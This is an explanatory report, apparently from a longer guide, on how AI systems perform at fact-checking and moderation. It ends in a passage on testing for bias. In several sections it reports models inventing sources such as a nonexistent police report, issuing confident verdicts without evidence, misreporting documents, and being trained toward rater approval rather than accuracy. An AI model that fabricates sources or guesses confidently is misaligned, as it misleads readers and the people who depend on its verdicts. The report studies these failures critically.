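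### When retrieved evidence does harm

In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues published a comparison of nine systems on four datasets. The two general-purpose language models in the main comparison were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model judged claims with no evidence, with evidence from an automatic search, and with evidence that human annotators had attached to the claim. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the smaller model and then for the larger one.

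| Dataset | Retrieved evidence instead of none | Annotated evidence instead of retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims from fact-checking sites) | +21.6 / +6.8 | +16 / +14 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | +0.3 / +0.3 | +19 / +18 |
| ClimateCheck (social media posts about climate) | −24.4 / −19.4 | +14 / +15 |
| ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked on Wikipedia) | +3.9 / +20.1 | +20 / +22 |

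Annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points on every dataset. Retrieved evidence improved accuracy on AVeriTeC, barely changed it on SciFact and sharply lowered it on ClimateCheck, where the smaller model's accuracy fell to 28%, below the 35% achieved by random guessing.

The evidence needed to check complex claims is hard to find. One AVeriTeC claim held that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search returned a figure of 70% from a different arm of the trial, so the system labelled the claim refuted. ClimateFEVER claims typically need two to five passages, often from different articles, and finding only one isn't enough to settle the claim. The best retriever found only about a third of the relevant passages in its top 20 results. The main problem on ClimateCheck is vocabulary, since a post that begins "LOL the ice caps are disappearing"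 shares few words with a scientific abstract.

Stronger models also have this problem. On a sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims, with the same prompt each time, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 51 correctly with no evidence, 24 with retrieved evidence and 55 with annotated evidence. On 55 ClimateCheck claims the differences were much smaller, with 38, 33 and 39 judged correctly. Letting the model request a second search raised its AVeriTeC score from 24 to 30 but lowered its ClimateCheck score from 33 to 31.

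Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Their evidence that better retrieval helps is convincing, but the size of the effect probably overstates what a better search engine would achieve. The search in the Claude test matched words and returned three passages, which is much cruder than the web search in a current chatbot. AVeriTeC's annotators wrote its evidence as questions and answers while checking each claim, so they had already done some of the reasoning. The claims also come from published fact-checks, which the model may have seen in training, and this could have raised its score when given no evidence.

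The prompt also affects measured accuracy. The Llama models were prompted to label how the evidence related to the claim, and "not enough information" was one of the options. A model that received three useless passages and chose that label followed its instructions, but it was marked wrong if the reference label was "refuted". The Llama models overused this label on informal and scientific claims, so some of the lost accuracy came from abstentions rather than false verdicts.

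For *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write false news stories, then extracted 1,337 checkable claims from them. When they gave a GPT-4 model Google results for the claims from GPT-4o's stories, it left far fewer undecided, but it gave more wrong verdicts as well as more correct ones. Even when the search returned nothing, the model usually gave a verdict.

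Rankings also changed from one dataset to the next. The SANCTUARY system had the best macro F1 on SciFact, at 0.70, but scored only 0.31 on ClimateCheck. A buyer who picks the winner of one benchmark may therefore get one of the worst systems for their own claims. An older type of model, trained on ClimateCheck and shown only the claim's text, scored 0.61 there. It had no evidence to check the claims against, so it must have predicted many of the labels from the wording of the posts.

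### Reading the evidence

Even when the right passage has been found, the model may not use it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tested this on five models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The researchers placed the correct evidence at 11 positions in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the total input length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

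Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence came near the beginning or end of the input, and longer inputs usually lowered it. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time when it saw only the claim and the evidence. Its accuracy fell to 52% when the evidence was in the middle of the longest input, below the 62% it scored with no evidence at all. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B was much steadier and never fell below 70% on the same dataset, so this weakness may matter less in current models. However, real search results may be harder to handle than these inputs, because passages about the right topic but the wrong year are harder to ignore than unrelated text about llamas.

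Comparing accuracy with and without evidence also gives a rough idea of how much a model relies on memory. Llama 3.1 70B classified 83% of ClimateFEVER claims correctly from the claim alone, and the evidence added only one point. A system like this can look as if it checks sources when it mostly recalls what it learned in training. (Usmanova and colleagues measured just 24% for the same model on ClimateFEVER without evidence. They used four labels instead of two, which probably explains much of the difference.)

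Giving models the correct evidence barely helped on HOVER, whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Qwen3-32B went from 64% to 65%, and the largest gain for any model was 10 points. Even with all the evidence they needed, these models got more than a third of the claims wrong. Better retrieval is therefore only part of the solution for claims like the mayor's.

### Checking only the obvious part

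A reader in a hurry might find the figure of 12 million passengers in the source and accept the whole sentence. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do the same in *When Verification Fails*. They wrote claims whose most obvious part agreed with the evidence and whose less obvious part contradicted it. To spot the contradiction, a model had to combine two pieces of the same source, such as two columns of a table. False claims in existing tests usually contain one obvious change, such as an altered number, so a model can reject them without checking anything else.

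The table shows the percentage of false claims that three of the models rejected, first for ordinary false claims and then for the new ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |

Every model did worse on the new claims, but the drops varied widely. With about 200 claims per cell, Gemini's 27-point drop on charts is too large to be chance, though GPT-5.4's two-point drop on tables could be. A model can also have a high rejection rate because it is reluctant to accept any claim. GPT-5.4 accepted only 56% of the true claims about charts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 53%, compared with 76% for Gemini.

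To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave the models a list of the relevant individual facts. This brought no consistent improvement, so the errors didn't come simply from missing those facts. Explaining how the facts fitted together did help. Supplying the final conclusion brought accuracy close to the maximum for trials and tables, though not for charts. In the mayor's case, a model could have both passenger totals and still fail to compare them.

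Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem either. When the team told Gemini to list every part of a claim and reject the claim unless the evidence supported all of them, it caught more false claims and rejected more true ones. Its mix of errors became more like Claude's. A platform can change the prompt to reduce one kind of error, but no prompt in this experiment reduced both.

### What models write when they are wrong

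In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the explanations models give for their verdicts. They collected about 20,000 true and false Chinese news claims from 2017 to 2024. They then had 11 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each explain their verdicts on 2,000 of the claims without web search. Annotators found flaws in 4,891 of the 22,000 explanations and sorted them into seven types.

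| Type of error | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or sources | 1,703 | 35% |
| Statements that contradict known facts | 1,340 | 27% |
| Conclusions from overly broad reasoning | 716 | 15% |
| Too vague or cautious to be useful | 451 | 9% |
| Misreading of the claim | 362 | 7% |
| Internal contradictions | 314 | 6% |
| Failure to follow the instructions | 5 | 0.1% |

In one case, the model confirmed a claim that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. No such crime had happened. The model cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, neither of which existed. When the team reworded claims that had caused errors, turning them into questions, GPT-4o's rate of invented facts fell to 14%.

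Misreadings are less common but especially relevant to complex claims, because most involve a qualifier or a negation. For example, a model rejected the claim that doctors can use antibiotics for COVID-19 patients who have a bacterial infection, because it ignored the condition about the infection.

About 91% of the flawed explanations came with a wrong verdict. The other 428 came with a correct one, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. The counts are based on what the models wrote, which may differ from what caused the error. All the models are at least a generation old, and access to search would change the mix of errors.

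### Why models guess

One explanation for why a model invents a police report instead of saying that it doesn't know is the way its answers are scored. Suppose a correct answer earns one point in training or on a benchmark, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. A model with a 20% chance of being right can then expect 0.2 points from guessing and zero from abstaining. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns more points, so the model learns to guess.

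A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and no answer scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, guessing raises the expected score only when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must exceed c ÷ (1 + c). A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty is one point, or more than 90% likely if the penalty is nine. Training on people's preferences can also encourage guessing if people like confident answers. Guo and colleagues suggest that this training may reward coherence over accuracy.

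Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, a figure the firm calls the hallucination rate (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

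The hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gets about 12% of all questions wrong by guessing. The rate also comes from factual questions rather than fact-checks, and a model given search results and a "not enough information" label may guess more or less often. The figures do show that a low rate of guessing is achievable, and a buyer should measure it separately from accuracy.

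### Confidence and accuracy

Guessing would do less harm if models sounded unsure when they guessed. A well-calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so when it reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from about 6 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 27 for the largest Llama model. Asking models to reason step by step, a common way to improve accuracy, widened the gap for 12 of the 16 models they tested.

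*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence more simply, by how often a model committed to "true" or "false". The study tested nine models, from Llama 2 to OpenAI's o1-preview, on 5,000 claims that fact-checkers had rated. Llama 2 7B gave a clear verdict on up to 88% of the claims, and about 60% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4o gave one on fewer than 40% of the claims but was right on up to 89% of those it judged.

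On 1,000 claims, a model with the first set of rates would give about 530 correct verdicts and 350 wrong ones, while a model with the second set would give about 360 correct and 40 wrong. The weaker model settles more claims, which makes it look more useful, but it makes almost nine times as many mistakes. It also costs far less, so small organizations are the most likely to use it. The trade-off isn't the same for every model. The newest one in the study, o1-preview, gave a verdict on 72% of the claims, and 84% of those verdicts were correct.

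*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) found the same caution in GPT-4o. On 61,514 claims in 30 languages, it was the most accurate of five models, at 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. All five models made more mistakes on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. This is a problem for fact-checking systems, which need to catch false claims stated as fact.

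### Recent events and other languages

Models are less accurate on claims about events after their training data ends. In *CANDY*, average accuracy was 77.3% on claims from before each model's cutoff and 70.4% on later ones. GPT-4o fell from 86.2% to 76.2%. Contamination may have raised the scores on older claims, so accuracy on the later claims better indicates how a model without search would handle new rumors.

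Accuracy also varied by subject, averaging 83% on culture and 80% on politics but 69% on disasters, when people most need quick answers. Models often failed to recognize that their knowledge was out of date and presented a former officeholder as the current one. Yao and colleagues found that models were weaker on local news than on national or international stories, and on changing events than on stable facts. The mayor's claim is both local and recent, and a search may not find much about it.

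Qazi and colleagues asked models about each claim in its own language. On the claims that models judged, accuracy was up to 4.3% lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, and models also gave clear verdicts less often. The gap between regions was larger. Five of the nine models were 6% to 12% less accurate on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North, and several of the larger models gave clear verdicts 22% to 28% less often. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 3.9% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

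Training a model on a language doesn't remove every gap. Guo and colleagues found that even models built for Chinese struggled with the traditional lunar calendar, scoring 19% on 100 questions about it. The models in all of these comparisons are old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gaps. A platform that serves Hindi speakers should test its system in Hindi, because an English score won't show whether the gap has narrowed.

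### When the reference label is wrong

Some apparent errors are due to the test rather than the model being tested. Usmanova and colleagues sampled 40 wrong verdicts and had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort them into real mistakes, faulty labels and debatable cases. Both judged that 38% of the supposed errors were faulty labels or debatable. This is a rough estimate, because their agreement was only moderate (kappa of 0.55) and models from one developer may make the same mistakes. The team still sensibly concludes from it that a difference of less than about five points between two systems may be only label noise.

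Complex claims are especially prone to this problem because they are often partly true. AVeriTeC uses one label both for claims with conflicting evidence and for claims that cherry-pick the facts, and its annotators had to decide when a partly false claim counted as refuted. No system scored an F1 above 0.22 for that label on either AVeriTeC or ClimateFEVER. ClimateFEVER's guidelines don't specify whether evidence must prove a claim or only be consistent with it. When guidelines leave this open, the model's answer and the official one may both be reasonable. Professional fact-checkers often disagree too.

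Label errors explain only some of the mistakes that models make. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and different models tended to be wrong about the same items in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having wrong answers in the answer key. Removing those items changed the average error by only 5.3%, so most of the shared error had another source.

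Testers who want to separate the two kinds of error should recheck some of the answers counted as correct, as well as those counted as wrong. An answer that matches a mistaken label is wrongly counted as correct, and reviewing only the disagreements can never lower the model's score. Reviewers shouldn't know which verdict came from the model.

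## Reducing factual errors

Poor retrieval causes many of the errors on complex claims, so developers can try to reduce them by giving the model better evidence. They can also use more computation on each claim, check the model's statements against its sources, or have people screen its output before the public sees it. All four approaches have helped in some tests, but their costs differ widely, and some of the largest reported gains come from tests that were much easier than checking a new claim.

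### Giving the model published fact-checks

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and the newest dates from March 2025. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information".

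The team also built a database of evidence by having GPT-3.5 write a one-paragraph summary of each of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. For each claim, they searched the database by meaning and added the three, six or nine closest summaries to the prompt. The table gives macro F1 for five of the models.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
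| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

Standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 when given only the claim. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, did little better. Three of the four beat their standard counterparts, by an average of 0.06, but the fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 0.03 lower than its counterpart.

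Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may have barely used its search results. The search version of GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking in 46% of its answers, so much of its improvement may have come from finding the published verdict.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the article about the claim under test. The right summary was among the three closest matches for 96% of claims and among the six closest for 98%. A model could score very well by picking the matching summary and copying its last line, though Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored only 0.38 even with the answer in its prompt. The jump to 0.90 shows that a system can look up a claim that fact-checkers have already settled, but it isn't evidence that the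 system can check a new one.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their experiment can't establish the claim about reasoning, because the summaries contain verdicts, and copying a verdict requires almost no reasoning. A harder test would remove the verdicts from the summaries, or remove the matching article, and measure how much of the gain remained.

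Looking up existing fact-checks helps with old rumors and costs little per claim, since it needs only a database search and a few extra paragraphs of input. Fact-checkers have already done the expensive work of checking the claims, but someone has to keep paying them to keep the database current.

The main danger is a claim with no matching fact-check. When the search missed the right summary, the models often gave a verdict anyway instead of answering "not enough information". This hardly affected their scores because the search rarely missed. On a live platform, many claims would have no fact-check to find, so the models would make far more errors of this kind.

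The choice of sources may also affect trust, since readers may reject a correct verdict that relies on outlets they distrust. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center found that the sources OpenAI's search models cited leaned left overall, though NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of them generally credible. The researchers measured lean by which party's supporters had shared a site's links on Twitter, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The most common value was −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, but the lean remained when they excluded PolitiFact. This scale describes a site's audience, so it doesn't show that the articles were slanted or the verdicts biased.

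### Spending more computation

A developer with no suitable archive can use more computation on each claim instead. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing so: using a larger model, asking the same model several times, and dividing the work among several roles. It tested them on 300 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, every method received the same evidence, a mix of the answers that human annotators had collected for it and passages written for other claims. No method could search for more, so the experiment measures how well each one reads evidence and judges the claim, separately from retrieval.

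The smaller model was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters (9B), and the larger was the 27-billion version (27B). In the table, "wrong verdicts" counts how often a method wrongly answered "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting evidence". Tokens and seconds are averages per claim.

| Method | Correct of 300 | Wrong verdicts | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, 9B | 186 | 50 | 3,754 | 46 |
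| One answer, 27B | 156 | 28 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 49 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Several roles, 9B | 164 | 36 | 17,244 | 111 |

The 27B model did worse than the 9B model because it answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93. One claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The 27B model answered "not enough information" because nothing in the evidence linked those names to the event. This stricter answer is defensible because the prompt required evidence for the whole claim.

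This result doesn't show that larger models are generally worse at checking facts. The researchers developed the prompt on the 9B model and didn't try one tuned for the larger model. They also turned off the models' reasoning and compressed the models to run on one machine.

Which model is better also depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. The 27B model gave 30 fewer correct answers than the 9B model, but 22 fewer wrong verdicts. If a correct answer earns one point and an unnecessary abstention earns zero, the larger model scores higher when the penalty for a wrong verdict is more than about 1.4 points. Against the vote of five, the break-even penalty is about 1.9 points. A newsroom that sends every abstention to a reporter might reasonably choose the model with fewer correct answers.

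The 9B model judged each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority verdict became its answer. This raised the share of correct answers by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 6.7. Changing the order of the passages changed at least one of the five verdicts on 100 of the 300 claims. The gain is probably real, but each additional correct answer took about 450,000 tokens.

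The method with several roles, which the researchers call a Tribunal, works in five steps:

1. An "Advocate" model reads the claim and the evidence and proposes findings. Each finding consists of a quotation and a statement that it supports or refutes the claim.
2. A "Challenger" model looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications, without access to the Advocate's answer.
3. Ordinary program code confirms that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
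4. An "Auditor" model decides what each quotation establishes. It doesn't receive the proposer's view of whether the quotation supports or refutes the claim.
5. The code admits a finding only if the Auditor's reading matches the proposer's, then applies a fixed rule. If all the admitted findings point the same way, that is the verdict. Unresolved findings on both sides mean conflicting evidence, and if there are no admitted findings the Tribunal abstains.

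The researchers tried six assignments of models to these roles, which got between 153 and 164 claims right. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal reached a verdict on 166 claims and was right on 78% of them, slightly better than the single model's 75%. But it abstained on 132 claims, and the single model had been right on 63 of those. Some abstentions came from rigid rules. One claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the evidence put the share between 8% and 11%. Three single models refuted the claim, but all six Tribunals abstained. In one Tribunal, the Auditor agreed with the proposers, but a rule then rejected the finding because the claim didn't state a time period.

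The Tribunal did better as a second opinion. Keeping the single model's answer unless the Tribunal reached a verdict gave 195 correct answers, about as many as the vote, at a similar cost. This method also replaced seven correct verdicts with wrong ones.

The Tribunal, unlike a vote, leaves a record of quotations that a person can inspect, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. In a separate test, the researchers removed the real evidence and left only passages about other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and a leftover passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The Advocate and the Challenger both quoted this passage as refuting the claim, the Auditor agreed, and the Tribunal issued a verdict. It gave verdicts on 38 of the 300 claims in this test, only slightly fewer than the single model's 43.

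The choice of Auditor mattered most. Tribunals with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models proposed the findings. Using an Auditor from another developer didn't make the errors more independent, which fits earlier evidence that different models often make the same mistakes. A buyer considering a product in which several models work together should therefore ask for a comparison with a simple vote at the same cost.

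### Checking statements against a source

Some tools check only whether a given document supports a statement. They can catch an explanation that cites a report for something the report doesn't contain. This problem is still common in current models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize a document. In October 2026, the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

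Gemini 4 Argon's rate of misreporting documents was 12.1%, up from 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Argon rarely guessed in Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions, so a model that seldom invents answers from memory can still misreport a document.

GauntletScore, a commercial product, checks statements against a document by combining answers from three models. It breaks each statement into parts and turns each part into a question with a fixed set of answers. Two fast, cheap models judge every statement. A slower, more expensive general-purpose model also judges it unless both cheap models are highly confident that the document supports the statement. The system stores every answer, so a reviewer can trace a verdict back to the answers that produced it.

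A fixed formula then combines the answers. It starts at even odds, and each answer multiplies the odds by a limited amount. Suppose a supporting answer multiplies them by four. Two independent supporting answers then give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If both answers have the same origin, the formula counts them once, giving odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. These multipliers are invented because the company keeps the real ones secret. An answer that contradicts the statement counts only if a second reader agrees.

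Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 statements paired with source documents. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects. GauntletScore got 79.51%, about the same as the best published system's 79.45%, and beat each of its two cheap readers by about two points. On a sample of 2,992 statements, it scored 80.0% and its expensive reader alone scored 79.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining the readers therefore had no clear advantage in accuracy over using the expensive one alone, and GauntletScore still had to consult that reader on about four statements in five.

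GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported statements and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of the cheap readers accepted 89% and caught 67%. If 100 of 1,000 statements were unsupported, GauntletScore would catch 77 of them and wrongly flag about 163 supported statements, so about a third of its flags would be right. The cheap reader would catch 67 and wrongly flag about 98. An editor would have to decide whether catching ten more unsupported statements is worth checking 65 more false alarms.

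GauntletScore did best on long news articles paired with multi-sentence summaries, where it scored 76.5% and the next best system scored 70.1%. Checking each sentence separately helped it find a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. But this part of the benchmark had only 57 unsupported statements, of which GauntletScore caught 33, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

Both researchers founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They ran the full test only once, on a version they had frozen beforehand, and published the system's answers, so anyone can recalculate the score. Nobody else can rerun the system, because its code, prompts and the names of its readers are secret. The benchmark supplied the source document every time, so the test did not cover the product's own web search. A tool of this kind will pass a false statement if the source contains the same error.

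### Having people screen what AI writes

X's Community Notes program shows a note publicly only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. AI systems have been able to write notes since September 2025, but people still rate them.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the scoring rule. Each rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. The algorithm then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

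predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is an overall average, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. In practice, raters with negative values tend to be on the left and those with positive values on the right. A note appears in public only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

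Multiplying the rater's viewpoint by the note's reduces the credit a note gets for support from its own side. Suppose a note has a viewpoint of 0.4, and two raters with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5 both call it helpful, which counts as a rating of 1. If μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for each rater, 0.8 remains to be explained. For the rater on the note's side, the product of the viewpoints is 0.2, which leaves 0.6 for the note's helpfulness. For the opponent, the product is −0.2, which leaves 1.0, so the opponent's approval counts for more.

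The algorithm also pulls scores toward zero when a note has few ratings. If a note's k ratings imply an average helpfulness of r, its score is roughly r × k ÷ (k + 9). A note with an average of 0.6 would score 0.32 after 10 ratings and stay hidden, but after 20 ratings it would score 0.41 and appear. This helps prevent a few chance ratings or a small group of friends from getting a note shown, but it can also keep good notes hidden because too few people rate them.

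Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer under these rules from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence about each post. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It skipped 29% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 7% for lack of evidence. The researchers compared the system's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

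Raters slightly preferred the AI notes to the human notes. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher 16% of the time, and the human note 13%.

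X showed 13% of the AI notes publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes. It offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes. Li and Bakker tried to correct for this by rescoring the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had slightly higher helpfulness scores, but the difference in how many would appear publicly was too small to rule out chance.

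The comparison is quite different across the whole platform. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute of 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But AI accounts wrote only about posts that users had already flagged, while people can write about any post. Part of the AI advantage may therefore come from the choice of posts, a difference that Li and Bakker's design largely removed.

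### How much of Community Notes AI now writes

In the seven months that R Street Institute studied, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all Community Notes on X and 13.9% of those shown publicly. Their share then rose quickly. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. According to the online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, which includes notes that AI drafted and people helped revise, the AI share peaked at 59% on May 5.

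*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI system that X's Community Notes team runs through several accounts. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown publicly. Of the posts with a public note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, so human writers still covered many posts that AI didn't. Because one system writes so many of the notes, a recurring flaw in it could affect a large share of the corrections that users see.

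AI notes use raters' time more efficiently. R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for every AI note that appeared and 908 for every human one. At its estimate of 1.5 minutes per rating, each visible AI note still takes more than seven hours of volunteer work. Screening also delays notes. According to Laprevotte, they appear an average of 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

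People can also improve a note before they vote on it. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions made these notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. But these notes appeared less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because they attracted too few ratings.

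### Whether helpful notes are accurate

Raters can find a note helpful even if it is inaccurate. In Li and Bakker's trial, raters could tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% versus 51%) and less often called them argumentative or biased. But among ratings below fully helpful, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24% versus 23%). The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to come from sourcing and tone, and the trial gives no reason to think they were more accurate.

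An accurate note can also fail if raters consider it unnecessary. They gave this reason in 37% of less favorable ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes corrected jokes or opinions as if they were factual claims. R Street Institute describes one note that correctly placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location. Such notes add no false information, but they waste raters' time. An accurate note on a divisive subject may also stay hidden because only one side will call it helpful.

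Human raters have stopped some false AI-written notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that raters kept one from appearing that called President Trump a private citizen during his second term. They also never approved an AI draft that misdated a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. But contributors can see drafts, and screenshots of this one spread anyway. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post he later deleted. A platform that relies on human screening needs to keep drafts private, or at least make them hard to mistake for approved notes.

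The best direct evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study, cited by Miller and colleagues, in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The study predates AI writers, and health claims usually have authoritative sources that a note can cite, so the result may not hold for notes written by AI or for breaking news.

X's own system also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Its developers trained one of its writing models on notes that people had found helpful. They trained another model to predict which drafts raters will approve, and the system discards the rest. A third model tracks the ratings and can delete a poorly rated note after only three. Because every stage is designed to increase approval, the system should produce more accurate notes if raters check sources carefully, but it could produce notes that are only more convincing if raters mostly respond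 to a confident tone and a familiar news site. Ratings would rise in either case. To find out which is happening, X could ask professional fact-checkers to verify a random sample of notes, both visible and hidden, without telling them who wrote each note or how people had rated it.

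## How to test moderation for racial and gender bias

A moderation system can be accurate overall even if most of its mistakes harm one group. It might remove harmless posts by Black users more often than harmless posts by white users, leave up more attacks on women than on Muslims, or change its decision about a post when only the author's name changes. Each problem needs its own test because a system can have one without the others.

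| Question | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system wrongly flag one group's posts more often? | Gap in wrongful-flag rates | FPR_A − FPR_B, where FPR = wrongly flagged posts ÷ all permitted posts |
| Does it miss attacks on one group more often? | Gap in missed-violation rates | FNR_A − FNR_B, where FNR = missed attacks on the group ÷ all attacks on it |
| Does an identity signal alone change the decision? | Average difference within matched pairs | d̄ = (1/n) × Σ(y_A − y_B), where y is 1 if the system flags a text and 0 if it doesn't |

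A and B stand for two groups or, in the last row, two versions of the same text. Testers have to group posts by author when measuring wrongful flags, which harm the author, and by target when measuring missed violations, which harm the people the post attacks. Many tests instead group posts by the identities they mention, because the text usually doesn't reveal the author's identity.

Whether a gap is unfair, and to whom, depends on what the platform does with the scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that scores any comment containing the word "gay" as toxic. On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, people can't easily discuss gay life. On a site where moderators review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, acceptable comments containing the word appear sooner, and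 other people's comments are delayed.

### Measuring unequal wrongful flags

Suppose a system flags 300 of 10,000 permitted posts from one group and 60 of 1,000 from another. The larger group has five times as many wrongful flags, but its rate is 3% and the smaller group's is 6%. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 10,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0077

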